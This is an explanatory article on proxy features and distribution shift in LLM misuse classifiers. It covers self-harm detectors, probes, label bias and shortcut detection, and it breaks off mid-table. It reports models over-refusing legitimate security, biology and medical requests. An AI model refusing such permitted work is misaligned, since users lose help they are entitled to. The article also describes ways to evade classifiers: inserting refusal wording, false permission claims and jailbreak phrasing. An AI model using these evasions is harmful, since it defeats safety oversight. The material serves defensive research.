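# Deciding whether to keep or drop proxy features in misuse classifiers when the data may shift

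## Misuse classifiers, proxy features and what shifts after release

A misuse classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's output, for harmful use, so that the operator can block it, send it to review or let it through. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) run such classifiers beside the main model to catch, for example, conversations about self-harm and requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of these classifiers learn from labelled examples and use whatever separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones, including words, topics and writing styles that merely accompany harm. After release, users and attackers change their habits, and some of the links between these features and harm weaken or reverse. The developer then has to decide which features the classifier should keep using.

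Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, document one such failure at IBM. They built a self-harm detector from 40,000 Reddit posts, split 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. They labeled posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. The detector correctly classified 97.15% of test posts from the same two forums. Zhang and Ren then ran it on 6,000 user submissions to a model-building platform and 20,000 records from internal logs of people's exchanges with LLMs. They write that false refusals make such detectors almost unusable in settings like these.

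### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A misuse classifier receives a prompt, a response or a whole exchange and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but flags more harmless requests. The operator decides what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes classifiers that run on every request, cover files and search results as well as the typed message, and pass many flagged requests to a less capable model.

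Three rates describe the situation. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful. Zhang and Ren published percentages for their log data; these counts reproduce them:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 74 |
| Not flagged | 57 | 19,837 |
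| Total | 89 | 19,911 |

Recall was 32 out of 89, or 36%. The false positive rate was 74 out of 19,911, or 0.37%, and the base rate was a little under half a percent. Accuracy was 99.35%, lower than the 99.56% that a detector would have scored by never flagging anything.

Despite the complaint about false refusals, the false positive rate was lower on the logs than on the Reddit test posts, where it was 1.77%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 98% to 30%, mostly because about half the test posts were harmful, while harm was rare in the logs. Had the detector kept its test-set recall and false positive rate on the logs, it would have raised about 85 correct flags and 350 false ones, for a precision of roughly 20%. Rare harm lowers any classifier's precision, but it does not explain why recall fell from 96% to 36%.

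Harm can be rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Developers therefore often set the threshold by how much ordinary traffic they are willing to flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set one Anthropic classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in a public dataset. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

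### Why the self-harm detector missed so much

Zhang and Ren hypothesized that machine-written text differs from human text and that people use LLMs for far more topics than two Reddit forums cover. They say they ran five experiments but don't number them, and the run on deployment data is presumably one of the five.

To test the effect of machine writing, Zhang and Ren had the language model T5 paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. In a further experiment to check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8 on cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in a model's numerical representation. This evidence is limited because a paraphrased Reddit post is not a chatbot's answer, and a high similarity score does not guarantee the same content. In one pair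 that they print, with a similarity of 0.91, the paraphrase omits the sentence in which the writer reports feeling alone, and the detector's classification changes. Still, the experiment suggests that the detector depended on wording to a worrying degree.

To test the hypothesis about topics, they ran the original detector over the logs, had people check its flags, and added some of the false alarms to the training data as a separate "neutral" class. The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 harmful log records, with 18 false alarms. Another version, which dropped the teenagers' posts and used only the log false alarms as harmless examples, caught 85, with 28 false alarms.

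Recall recovered even though neither version had any new harmful examples to learn from. A plausible explanation is that the original detector had learned to tell one forum from the other, and that a broader set of harmless text made it rely on features closer to self-harm itself. That favours the hypothesis about topics over the one about machine writing. There are two reasons for caution. The new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to another source. Zhang and Ren also kept only records on which all five annotators agreed, which removes the ambiguous cases.

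### Three common forms

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled text to return a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues made theirs from small Claude models.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request, instead of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a probe takes very little extra computation because the main model computes these activations anyway.

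A prompted language model is a general-purpose model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It needs no special training but can be expensive, so Kramár and colleagues use a probe for the clear cases and call the language model only for the uncertain ones.

The evidence on which form works best is mixed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found that asking GPT-4 and other general models of the time whether a prompt was harmful worked better than the dedicated products they tested. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, missed nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, and Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that the dedicated systems were matching surface patterns. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful segments in records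 of AI agents at work, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the LLM Kimi K3. The two results do not contradict each other, because Alfano and colleagues had trained their probe on over a million labelled segments from that one domain. Such training seems to help a great deal where suitable data exists.

### Features, proxies and shortcuts

A feature is anything about an input that changes the classifier's score. Developers supply some features themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18, rather than misuse, from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the user is typically active. A developer who stops trusting account age can delete that input and refit the model.

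A developer can't directly delete a feature that a fine-tuned language model has learned, such as "mentions a virus", because nobody entered it as an input and no single weight holds it. To remove it, the developer has to change the training data and retrain, or find the internal components that carry the feature and suppress them.

A proxy feature accompanies harmful requests but isn't what makes them harmful. Topic is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would stop many legitimate users. In August 2026, a narrower classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Some proxies are hard to avoid. Anthropic notes that legitimate penetration testing, where security professionals attack a system with its owner's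 permission, differs from the harmful kind in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request seldom establishes either, so a classifier that sees only the text has to rely on proxies.

A shortcut is a proxy feature that a model learned because it sufficed on the training data. It relies on a spurious correlation, which means the feature and the label occur together in the data for some reason other than the feature making an input harmful, often because of how someone assembled the data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used training set for classifiers that judge a model's responses. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in it were labelled harmless. Refusals are usually harmless, but a response can contain both refusal language and harmful content. Feng and colleagues found that inserting refusal language into a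 harmful response could change a classifier's verdict to harmless. They reduced this effect, but did not eliminate it, by suppressing selected internal components in seven classifiers, which lowered the average failure rate on one benchmark from 16.39% to 3.44%.

Shortcuts cause both missed attacks and false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes training sets for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Certain trigger words are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones, so a model can reach a low training error by detecting those words. It then misses attacks that avoid them and refuses harmless text that contains them. Shortcuts can still be a minority of the features a classifier weights most heavily. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), they made up 28% of the top 50 internal features by weight for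 one model and 44% for another, judged by whether each feature kept its value on data sources absent from training.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets later. Write X for the input and Y for its label, harmful or harmless. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, sets out the usual scheme. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

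P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y),

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

**The mix of inputs changes.** Users send different kinds of text, but any given text is as harmful as before. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Kramár and colleagues encountered it with prompt length, when probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. The harmful part may be a small portion of a long prompt, and averaging over the whole prompt dilutes it.

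**The base rate changes.** In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a company opens a model to the public after a trial with vetted security professionals. Harmful and harmless requests might each look the same as they did in the trial, but their proportions would differ. The classifier's recall and false positive rate would then stay the same while its precision changed, as in the calculation for the self-harm detector.

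**The link between a feature and harm changes.** This change in P(Y|X) is usually called concept shift or concept drift. Suppose the phrase "developer mode" appears mostly in jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A software company then gives that name to an ordinary setting, and the phrase starts appearing in requests for technical support. A classifier that learned to flag the phrase will now be wrong most of the time when it does so.

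The categories are hard to tell apart when a classifier relies on only part of the text. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assume that the correct label of a complete prompt never changes, so only the mix of prompts and the base rate can change. Even so, a detector trained on one month of data went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months. In the "developer mode" example, too, new requests containing the same phrase arrived, and no complete request need have changed its label. The decision to keep or drop a feature depends on whether the feature's own link to harm has held, whatever the cause of any change.

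A change in that link is the hardest of the three to detect. Suppose 1,000 requests a day contain the phrase and the classifier flags them all. In the first month 600 are harmful, and a year later 60 are. The classifier still flags 1,000 requests a day with the same scores, so a dashboard of inputs and scores shows no change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that data from before and after a concept shift can have the same distribution when the labels are ignored. A new mix of inputs, by contrast, is visible in the inputs. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains that a new base rate can show up in the classifier's scores, provided that harmful and harmless inputs each look as they did before.

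Developers need newly labeled data to detect a shift that changes only how inputs relate to labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, observes that a classifier's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% with no error signal until someone labels new data, which may take days or weeks. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this type of shift, known as concept shift, the hardest for any model that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

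### The decision

Either dropping or keeping a suspected proxy feature can be a mistake. Requests for help with biological weapons are about biology, so a classifier that doesn't use the topic as a feature will probably miss some of them or need a lower threshold to catch them. But if the link between the topic and harm has changed, keeping the feature at its old weight will cause the classifier to block students and doctors or pass harmful requests that lack the expected signs. Which error is worse depends on how much the feature adds to the classifier's other features and how much its link to harm is likely to change.

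## Sorting features by why they accompany harm

A developer can make a rough prediction of how stable a feature will be before collecting any new data. For each candidate feature, they write down why it accompanies harm and what would have to happen for it to stop. The notes for five invented features might look like this:

| Feature | Why it accompanies harm | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
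| Asks a child to keep a conversation secret | It is part of the harm | A new policy, or a sender with an innocent reason |
| Claims to have permission | It is an effect of harmful intent: attackers make the claim to get past safeguards | Attackers drop the claim, or more honest users make it |
| Is in Dutch | It shares a cause with harm: a fraud group in the Netherlands was active while the developer collected data | The group stops, or the product launches in the Netherlands |
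| Mentions an exploit | Harm needs it, but so does a lot of harmless work | More security professionals start using the product |
| Ends in two exclamation marks | It is an artefact: a contractor wrote the harmful examples from one template | Requests arrive from any other source |

The theory behind such predictions comes from causal inference. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) assumes that causal relationships stay the same when the data change, while other associations may not. These other associations can come from a common cause or from selection. As an example of a common cause, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing and also give more "helpful" votes, so upbeat reviews look helpful. As an example of selection, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror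 films get that many, then horror looks like a sign of quality. The first association can disappear in a dataset with fewer books, and the second in a dataset with more obscure films.

Under this assumption and some further conditions, including an unchanged base rate, Veitch and colleagues prove that among classifiers that ignore the unstable attribute, the one that does best on the training data also does best on the new data. They do not prove that this classifier beats one that uses the attribute. The assumption is also less likely to hold for misuse than for film reviews, because an operator can rewrite its policy on what counts as harmful.

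### The five reasons in practice

Features that are part of the harm should be the most stable. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that acts such as requesting secrecy, extracting payment and isolating someone exist in every language, while the words for them differ. This seems plausible, but they have not tested it, because they know of no suitable test sets for grooming, coercion or scams. They did test whether five open moderation systems could rank implicit hate above harmless text that resembles hate. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. A developer who lists "asks for secrecy" as a feature therefore can't assume that the classifier detects the act rather than a few familiar phrases. Whether a message is harmful can also depend on facts outside it. In the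 paper's example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

A claim of permission, by contrast, is evidence about the person making the request and does nothing to make the request harmful. Its value as evidence depends on who else makes the same claim. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, against 11.6% of the others. Removing the claims while keeping the tasks the same lowered the 21.8% rate to 13.7%. One of the paper's hypotheses is that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which attackers often lie about being security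 researchers. If so, the models applied a pattern learned from attackers to people who were telling the truth. The refusals came from the main models, not from separate misuse classifiers, but a classifier trained on jailbreaks could easily learn the same association. Users can also add or remove such a claim on purpose, which makes it an even less stable feature.

Language, region and profession can share a cause with harm, or with the labels, without affecting whether a given request is harmful. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image prompts in five English dialects and then ran safety filters on them. One filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 43.8% in Chicano English and 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in Standard American English but 25.4% in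 Jamaican English. The content was the same in every dialect, so the differences can only be errors. Random typos that altered the prompts' numerical representations by a similar amount did not have the same effect. Kim and colleagues traced the problem to training data dominated by Standard American English, and training a filter on equal amounts of each variety removed it. A feature of this kind may therefore make one classifier too strict and another too lenient, even for the same dialect.

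Domain vocabulary is probably the hardest case because attackers and defenders both need to discuss exploits. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate for other prompts. Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), both central to defensive work. Campbell and colleagues describe the other prompts as semantically equivalent, but the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of prompts contained the terms. The comparison therefore seems to be with all the remaining prompts rather than matched rewordings, so some of the gap may come from differences between tasks.

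The words also explain only part of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one. Security terms and authorisation claims together gave an AUC of 0.572, where 0.5 is chance, while numerical representations of the whole prompt gave 0.827. A developer who lists "exploit" as the feature may therefore be describing a broader one, such as how closely the prompt relates to hacking.

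In a more recent example from medicine, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of preclinical exam questions and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. Anthropic launched the model with a broad block on biology, which may explain the refusals, but the study could not establish the cause from outside the company.

When a feature is the name of a technique, it helps to ask what the technique is used for. When Alfano and colleagues wrote objectives for their cyber training data, they treated developing patches as always harmless, and deploying worms and stealing credentials as always harmful. They treated penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when done for a harmful purpose. A mention of network scanning will therefore predict harm only as long as the mix of purposes behind it stays the same.

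Artefacts come from how the data was assembled or labelled. Examples include the refusal wording in training sets for response classifiers, described earlier, and the names of groups. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dixon and colleagues, which showed that these names become false signs of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. Of the five kinds of link, artefacts are the most likely to fail on data from a new source.

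A feature can accompany harm for more than one reason. The word "exploit" may be common in harmful training examples both because attacks require exploits and because the contractor who wrote the examples liked the word. The developer should record both reasons, since the contractor's preference will not carry over to real traffic even if attackers' need for exploits does.

### Which features a developer can simply delete

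Researchers often call any feature that a model should not rely on "spurious". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show that this word covers two quite different things. They separate them with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's correct label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

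An irrelevant feature scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. For example, replacing the title "Titanic" in a film review with another title doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, because removing it can reverse the meaning, but low on sufficiency, because many positive reviews contain it. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary, although they are not sufficient.

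The same questions apply to misuse. Replacing "exploit" with "manual" in a request for a working exploit against a neighbour's router probably makes the request harmless, so the word is necessary here. Adding "exploit" to a harmless question about the history of computer security leaves it harmless, so the word is not sufficient. Two exclamation marks are neither necessary nor sufficient. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a language model can generate the replacements and people can then label the results. They concede that this is expensive, and say that knowledge of the domain is often enough to judge whether each probability is high or low. The labels have to record whether the new request is actually harmful, which can't be determined from the classifier's own score.

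Deletion suits irrelevant features because no correct label depends on them. A necessary feature helps determine the label in combination with other features, so deleting it also removes those combinations. For example, "exploit" suggests legitimate testing when it appears with "my own test server" but misuse when it appears with "my neighbour's router". A classifier that cannot represent "exploit" can't learn either pattern properly. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy, while removing an irrelevant one did not.

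Adding harmless training examples may work better for a necessary feature. Sabadin and colleagues discuss an earlier test of four hate-speech classifiers. The classifiers were almost always right about harmless profanity, but they were right in only about 18% to 40% of cases where people used a reclaimed slur about their own group. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, which contained many harmless uses of profanity but few of reclaimed slurs.

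The distinction also affects how to test a classifier. If a feature is irrelevant, the developer can change it and check that the score stays the same. That test is misleading for a necessary feature, because changing the feature should change the score. The developer instead needs harmful and harmless requests that all contain the feature. These are hard to build, because whatever makes the harmless ones harmless is another feature, which the classifier may not have learned to use. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of this kind, both meant to show whether it relied too much on word overlap between two sentences. The model got 56.2% of the critical examples right in one set and 93.6% in the other, so a bad result on a single set is weak evidence about the feature itself.

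Two of the five reasons fit this scheme awkwardly. Rewriting a harmful request in another language doesn't make it harmless, and neither does deleting a false claim of permission, so both features count as irrelevant. But they may still carry information about who is asking, so only artefacts are easy to justify dropping; dropping these two features can make harmful requests harder to find while the features still accompany harm.

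### When the label is itself a proxy

Labels record what an annotator, a language model or an earlier classifier classed as harmful, although the argument so far has treated them as records of harm itself. Those classifications can depend on the feature in question. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), some older models trained to follow instructions labelled too little text as abusive, while others with safety training labelled too much.

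In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) propose excluding a feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the label and with the true outcome in opposite directions.

Their main example is a tool that predicts future arrests as a stand-in for future crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose also that where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes, but that heavier policing makes an arrest more likely. The person in the heavily policed area then probably committed fewer crimes than the other. We should expect that person to commit fewer crimes in future too, but to be arrested more often. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime.

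Misuse classifiers can have the same problem when they use an account's past flags. If an old classifier was too quick to flag professional vocabulary, a professional with three flags has probably done less harm than another user with three flags, but is more likely to get a fourth.

The mathematics is short. Let Y be true harm, Y′ the label, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Write Ŷ(X,Z) for the average label given X and Z, which is what an ideal classifier trained on the labels would output, and Ŷ(X) for the average label given X alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding Z changes the mean squared error against true harm by

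E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X,Z)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)].

The difference between the first two terms measures how much Z helps to predict the label, and it is never negative. The last term measures whether the scores that use Z move with true harm among requests that are otherwise alike. If they move against it, the covariance is negative, so the whole expression is positive and adding Z has increased the error. When the score is linear in Z, this reduces to the rule about opposite directions. The rule also excludes a feature that affects the score but is uncorrelated with true harm once the other features are known.

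Now for an invented case. Suppose 2,000 requests have equal content and differ only in whether they use professional vocabulary.

| | Requests | Actually harmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional vocabulary | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |
| No professional vocabulary | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 40 (4%) |

A classifier that learns from these labels and uses the feature gives professional requests a score of 0.08 and other requests 0.04. It rates professional requests as twice as risky as the others, when they are actually a third as risky. If reviewers have time for 1,000 requests and start with the highest scores, they find 10 harmful ones. A classifier without the feature gives every request a score of 0.06, and reviewers who then choose 1,000 at random find 20 harmful ones on average.

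An ordinary test would not reveal this, because it measures error against the labels. The squared error against the labels is 0.0560 with the feature and 0.0564 without it, so the feature appears to help. But the feature raises the squared error against true harm from 0.0212 to 0.0220.

If the gap in the labels and the true gap in harm have opposite directions, that is enough to justify excluding a feature, but a feature can increase the error even when they don't. With a single yes-or-no feature, as here, the formula implies that using the feature increases the error whenever the true gap is less than half the gap in the labels. The labels here differ by 4 percentage points, so professional requests would have to be harmful at least 2 points more often than the others for the feature to be worth using.

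The argument does not justify dropping features whenever the labels are poor. If the labelling errors are random noise unrelated to any feature, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features help on average, or at least do no harm. The choice depends on whether the errors are related to the feature. This is hard to know because the data contain only the labels, not the truth. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate the true offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions under some assumptions about crime and worsened them under others.

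Another example comes from health systems, which want to find the patients with the greatest medical needs but often predict medical costs instead. The data were built to resemble real patient records and included a direct measure of medical need. A model with 128 predictors, which left out past costs and demographics, found more high-need patients than a model with all 150, regardless of how many places the programme had.

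When true labels are too expensive to collect in bulk, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting them for a small subset. A misuse team could ask experts to re-examine random samples of requests with and without the feature, using as much context as possible. They would need roughly 770 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. A cheaper check is to write the same request in professional and plain language and give the versions to different annotators. If the labels differ systematically, the labelling depends on the vocabulary, but this check would not show how often each kind of user means harm.

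### Leaving doubtful passages unlabelled

Some teams try to limit labelling errors by discarding labels they cannot trust. Alfano and colleagues did this in November 2026 for the Iris Cyber Probe, the cyber misuse probe mentioned earlier. A language model first splits each conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a language-model judge then works through a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy, using only the conversation up to that point. When an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if all the outcomes the judge can still reach are the same. Otherwise it stays in the conversation as context, but the probe gets no training signal from it.

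*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to single words. Its procedure queries a language model twice for the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe, suggesting in one query that the prompt is safe and in the other that it is unsafe. For an unsafe prompt, only the unsafe words that appear in both answers become labels.

Agreement of this kind should remove labels that depend on a close call or on the wording of a question, but it does not correct a bias that affects every answer. If a judge consistently treats professional vocabulary as suspicious, all its branches may agree on the wrong label. The judge for the Iris Cyber Probe made some consistent-looking mistakes. When Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks of harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the judge had labeled harmless, many appeared to contain real harm.

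Discarding doubtful chunks can also introduce a selection artefact. Penetration testing is harmful or harmless depending on its purpose, so chunks about it are more likely to be ambiguous than chunks about patches or worms. If the harmless ones are ambiguous more often than the harmful ones, discarding ambiguous chunks will make penetration testing look more harmful in the training data than it is in real use. The evaluation would not show this, because Alfano and colleagues excluded unlabelled chunks from it too. A developer who adopts the procedure should have experts label a random sample of the discarded chunks, and compare how often each suspected proxy feature appears in that sample and in the retained data.

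## Finding the proxies a trained classifier relies on

After listing the features a classifier could have learned, the developer still has to find out what it did learn. There are four main ways to do this, and it makes sense to start with the one that needs the fewest resources. Counting words requires only the training data, while setting two features against each other requires new data and repeated training.

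### Counting which words go with which label

The first step is to look for words that appear mostly under one label. The obvious measure is p(y|w), the share of prompts containing the word w that have the label y. Its weakness is that a word that appears in only one prompt always gets a perfect score. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, therefore rank phrases by local mutual information (LMI):

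LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) ).

Here p(w, y) is the share of all prompts that contain the word and have the label, and p(y) is the share that have the label. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among prompts with the word than overall. Multiplying by p(w, y) ranks frequent words higher.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and the word "bypass" appears in 200 prompts, 160 of them harmful. Then p(w, y) is 0.16, p(y|w) is 0.8 and p(y) is 0.5, so the LMI is 0.16 × ln 1.6, or about 0.075. A word that appears in two prompts, both harmful, has a higher p(y|w) of 1, but its LMI is only 0.002 × ln 2, or about 0.0014.

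Schuster and colleagues applied the measure to FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The phrase most associated with refuted claims was "did not", and 83% of its uses in the training data were in such claims. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were also strongly associated with them. The annotators had written many of the false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them. As a result, a model that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

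The same calculation works on safety data. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that the top signs of a harmless prompt in the training data of WildGuard, a safety classifier, were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can".

A high LMI is only a reason to suspect a word, because LMI describes the training data and the classifier may have ignored the word. The word may also be part of the harm, and the developer has to judge this from the reasons written down earlier.

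A list of phrases can also be incomplete. Schuster and colleagues wrote new pairs of claims and evidence in which no phrase favoured either label. The accuracy of three models fell from 81–86% to 56–59% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They then reweighted the training data so that the give-away phrases barely predicted the label, but this raised the accuracy of one of the models, BERT, on the new pairs only from 58.3% to 61.6%. BERT may have been using cues that no list of short phrases contains. Coefficient retention is a measure applied to a model's internal features instead of phrases, and it requires data from several sources.

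### Comparing the classifier with a word-count baseline

The next step is to train a very simple classifier on word counts and run it on the same test data. Naive Bayes, for example, adds up how strongly each word or short phrase points to each label and ignores word order beyond those phrases. If the simple classifier does about as well as the real one, surface cues are enough to solve the test, and a high score is weak evidence that the real classifier detects harm.

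Wang, Wei and colleagues made this comparison in *False Sense of Security* (2025) for probes that read a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt. They mixed sets of harmful prompts with sets of ordinary instructions or questions and held out 20% of each mixture for testing. The probes classified more than 98% of the test prompts correctly. Naive Bayes classified between 84% and 100% correctly, and usually more than 95%.

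Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on datasets absent from training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two other sets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Harmful training set | Test prompts from the training sets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
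| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

On the last two datasets, accuracy is the same as recall, so the probes missed most of the harmful prompts. Larger models did not help. A probe on Gemma-3-27B trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the HarmBench prompts.

One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would group the new harmful prompts with the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

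These figures probably understate how well probes work. They are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they can fall sharply when all the scores on a new dataset shift down together, even if harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on 12 safety datasets at a time and tested them on a thirteenth. With HarmBench left out, their basic Llama-3.1-8B probe ranked prompts with an AUC of about 0.81, which is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, though far from good enough for a product. The more varied training data may account for part of the difference from the earlier figures.

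Classifiers that use only word counts do well on many other safety datasets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that in many public datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label, so probes reach nearly perfect scores after very few examples. For the Polish safety classifier *Baszta* (2026), a word-count baseline scored 0.868 on validation data, averaged over categories of harm, and the fine-tuned language model scored 0.911. On a dataset from another source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496, so most of what either model had learned did not transfer.

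A classifier that scores the same as a surface-cue baseline may still use other cues, since two classifiers can reach the same answers for different reasons. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a test that its developers discarded because of this ambiguity. The task was to separate unsafe help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A word-count baseline and a probe both solved it, even on a family of topics left out of training, so the test could not show whether the probe detected anything beyond the words.

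A developer can learn more by comparing the classifier's errors with the baseline's on individual prompts. Suppose each is right on 950 of 1,000 test prompts. If the classifier is also wrong on 45 of the 50 prompts that the baseline gets wrong, the two probably rely on similar cues. If it is right on 45 of them, it must be using something else as well. The developer can also change the vocabulary of the test prompts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word-count baselines did much worse when the test left out the keywords seen in training, or when harmful and harmless texts shared the same words. A classifier that still performs well under those conditions is less likely to be a keyword detector.

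Some probes do better than word counts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets than a probe trained on the same synthetic data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) addresses the criticism by Wang and colleagues. Its probes, which predict whether a safety classifier's verdict agrees with the operator's policy, caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, while word and character features caught between 7% and 56%. The probes led by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons. This is good evidence that activations can carry more information than surface text, although finding a classifier's mistakes is a different task from recognising a harmful prompt.

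A poor baseline score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because not all shortcuts are words. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that position in the conversation and text lengths were enough to reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard evaluation of prompt-injection probes. Developers should therefore train a second baseline on information about each input other than its words, such as its length, position, format and source.

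### Removing the harm and keeping the form

The first two methods examine the data more than the classifier. To test the classifier itself, a developer can take harmful prompts, replace whatever makes them harmful, and leave the rest unchanged. A classifier that responds to harm should stop flagging the edited prompts.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do the editing. Their instructions asked for harmless words that resemble the originals, with the same grammar and number of words, so that "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". In a further step, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove the phrasing typical of the harmful dataset. These are the results for a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca:

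| AdvBench prompts | Right answer | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Flag | 99.5% |
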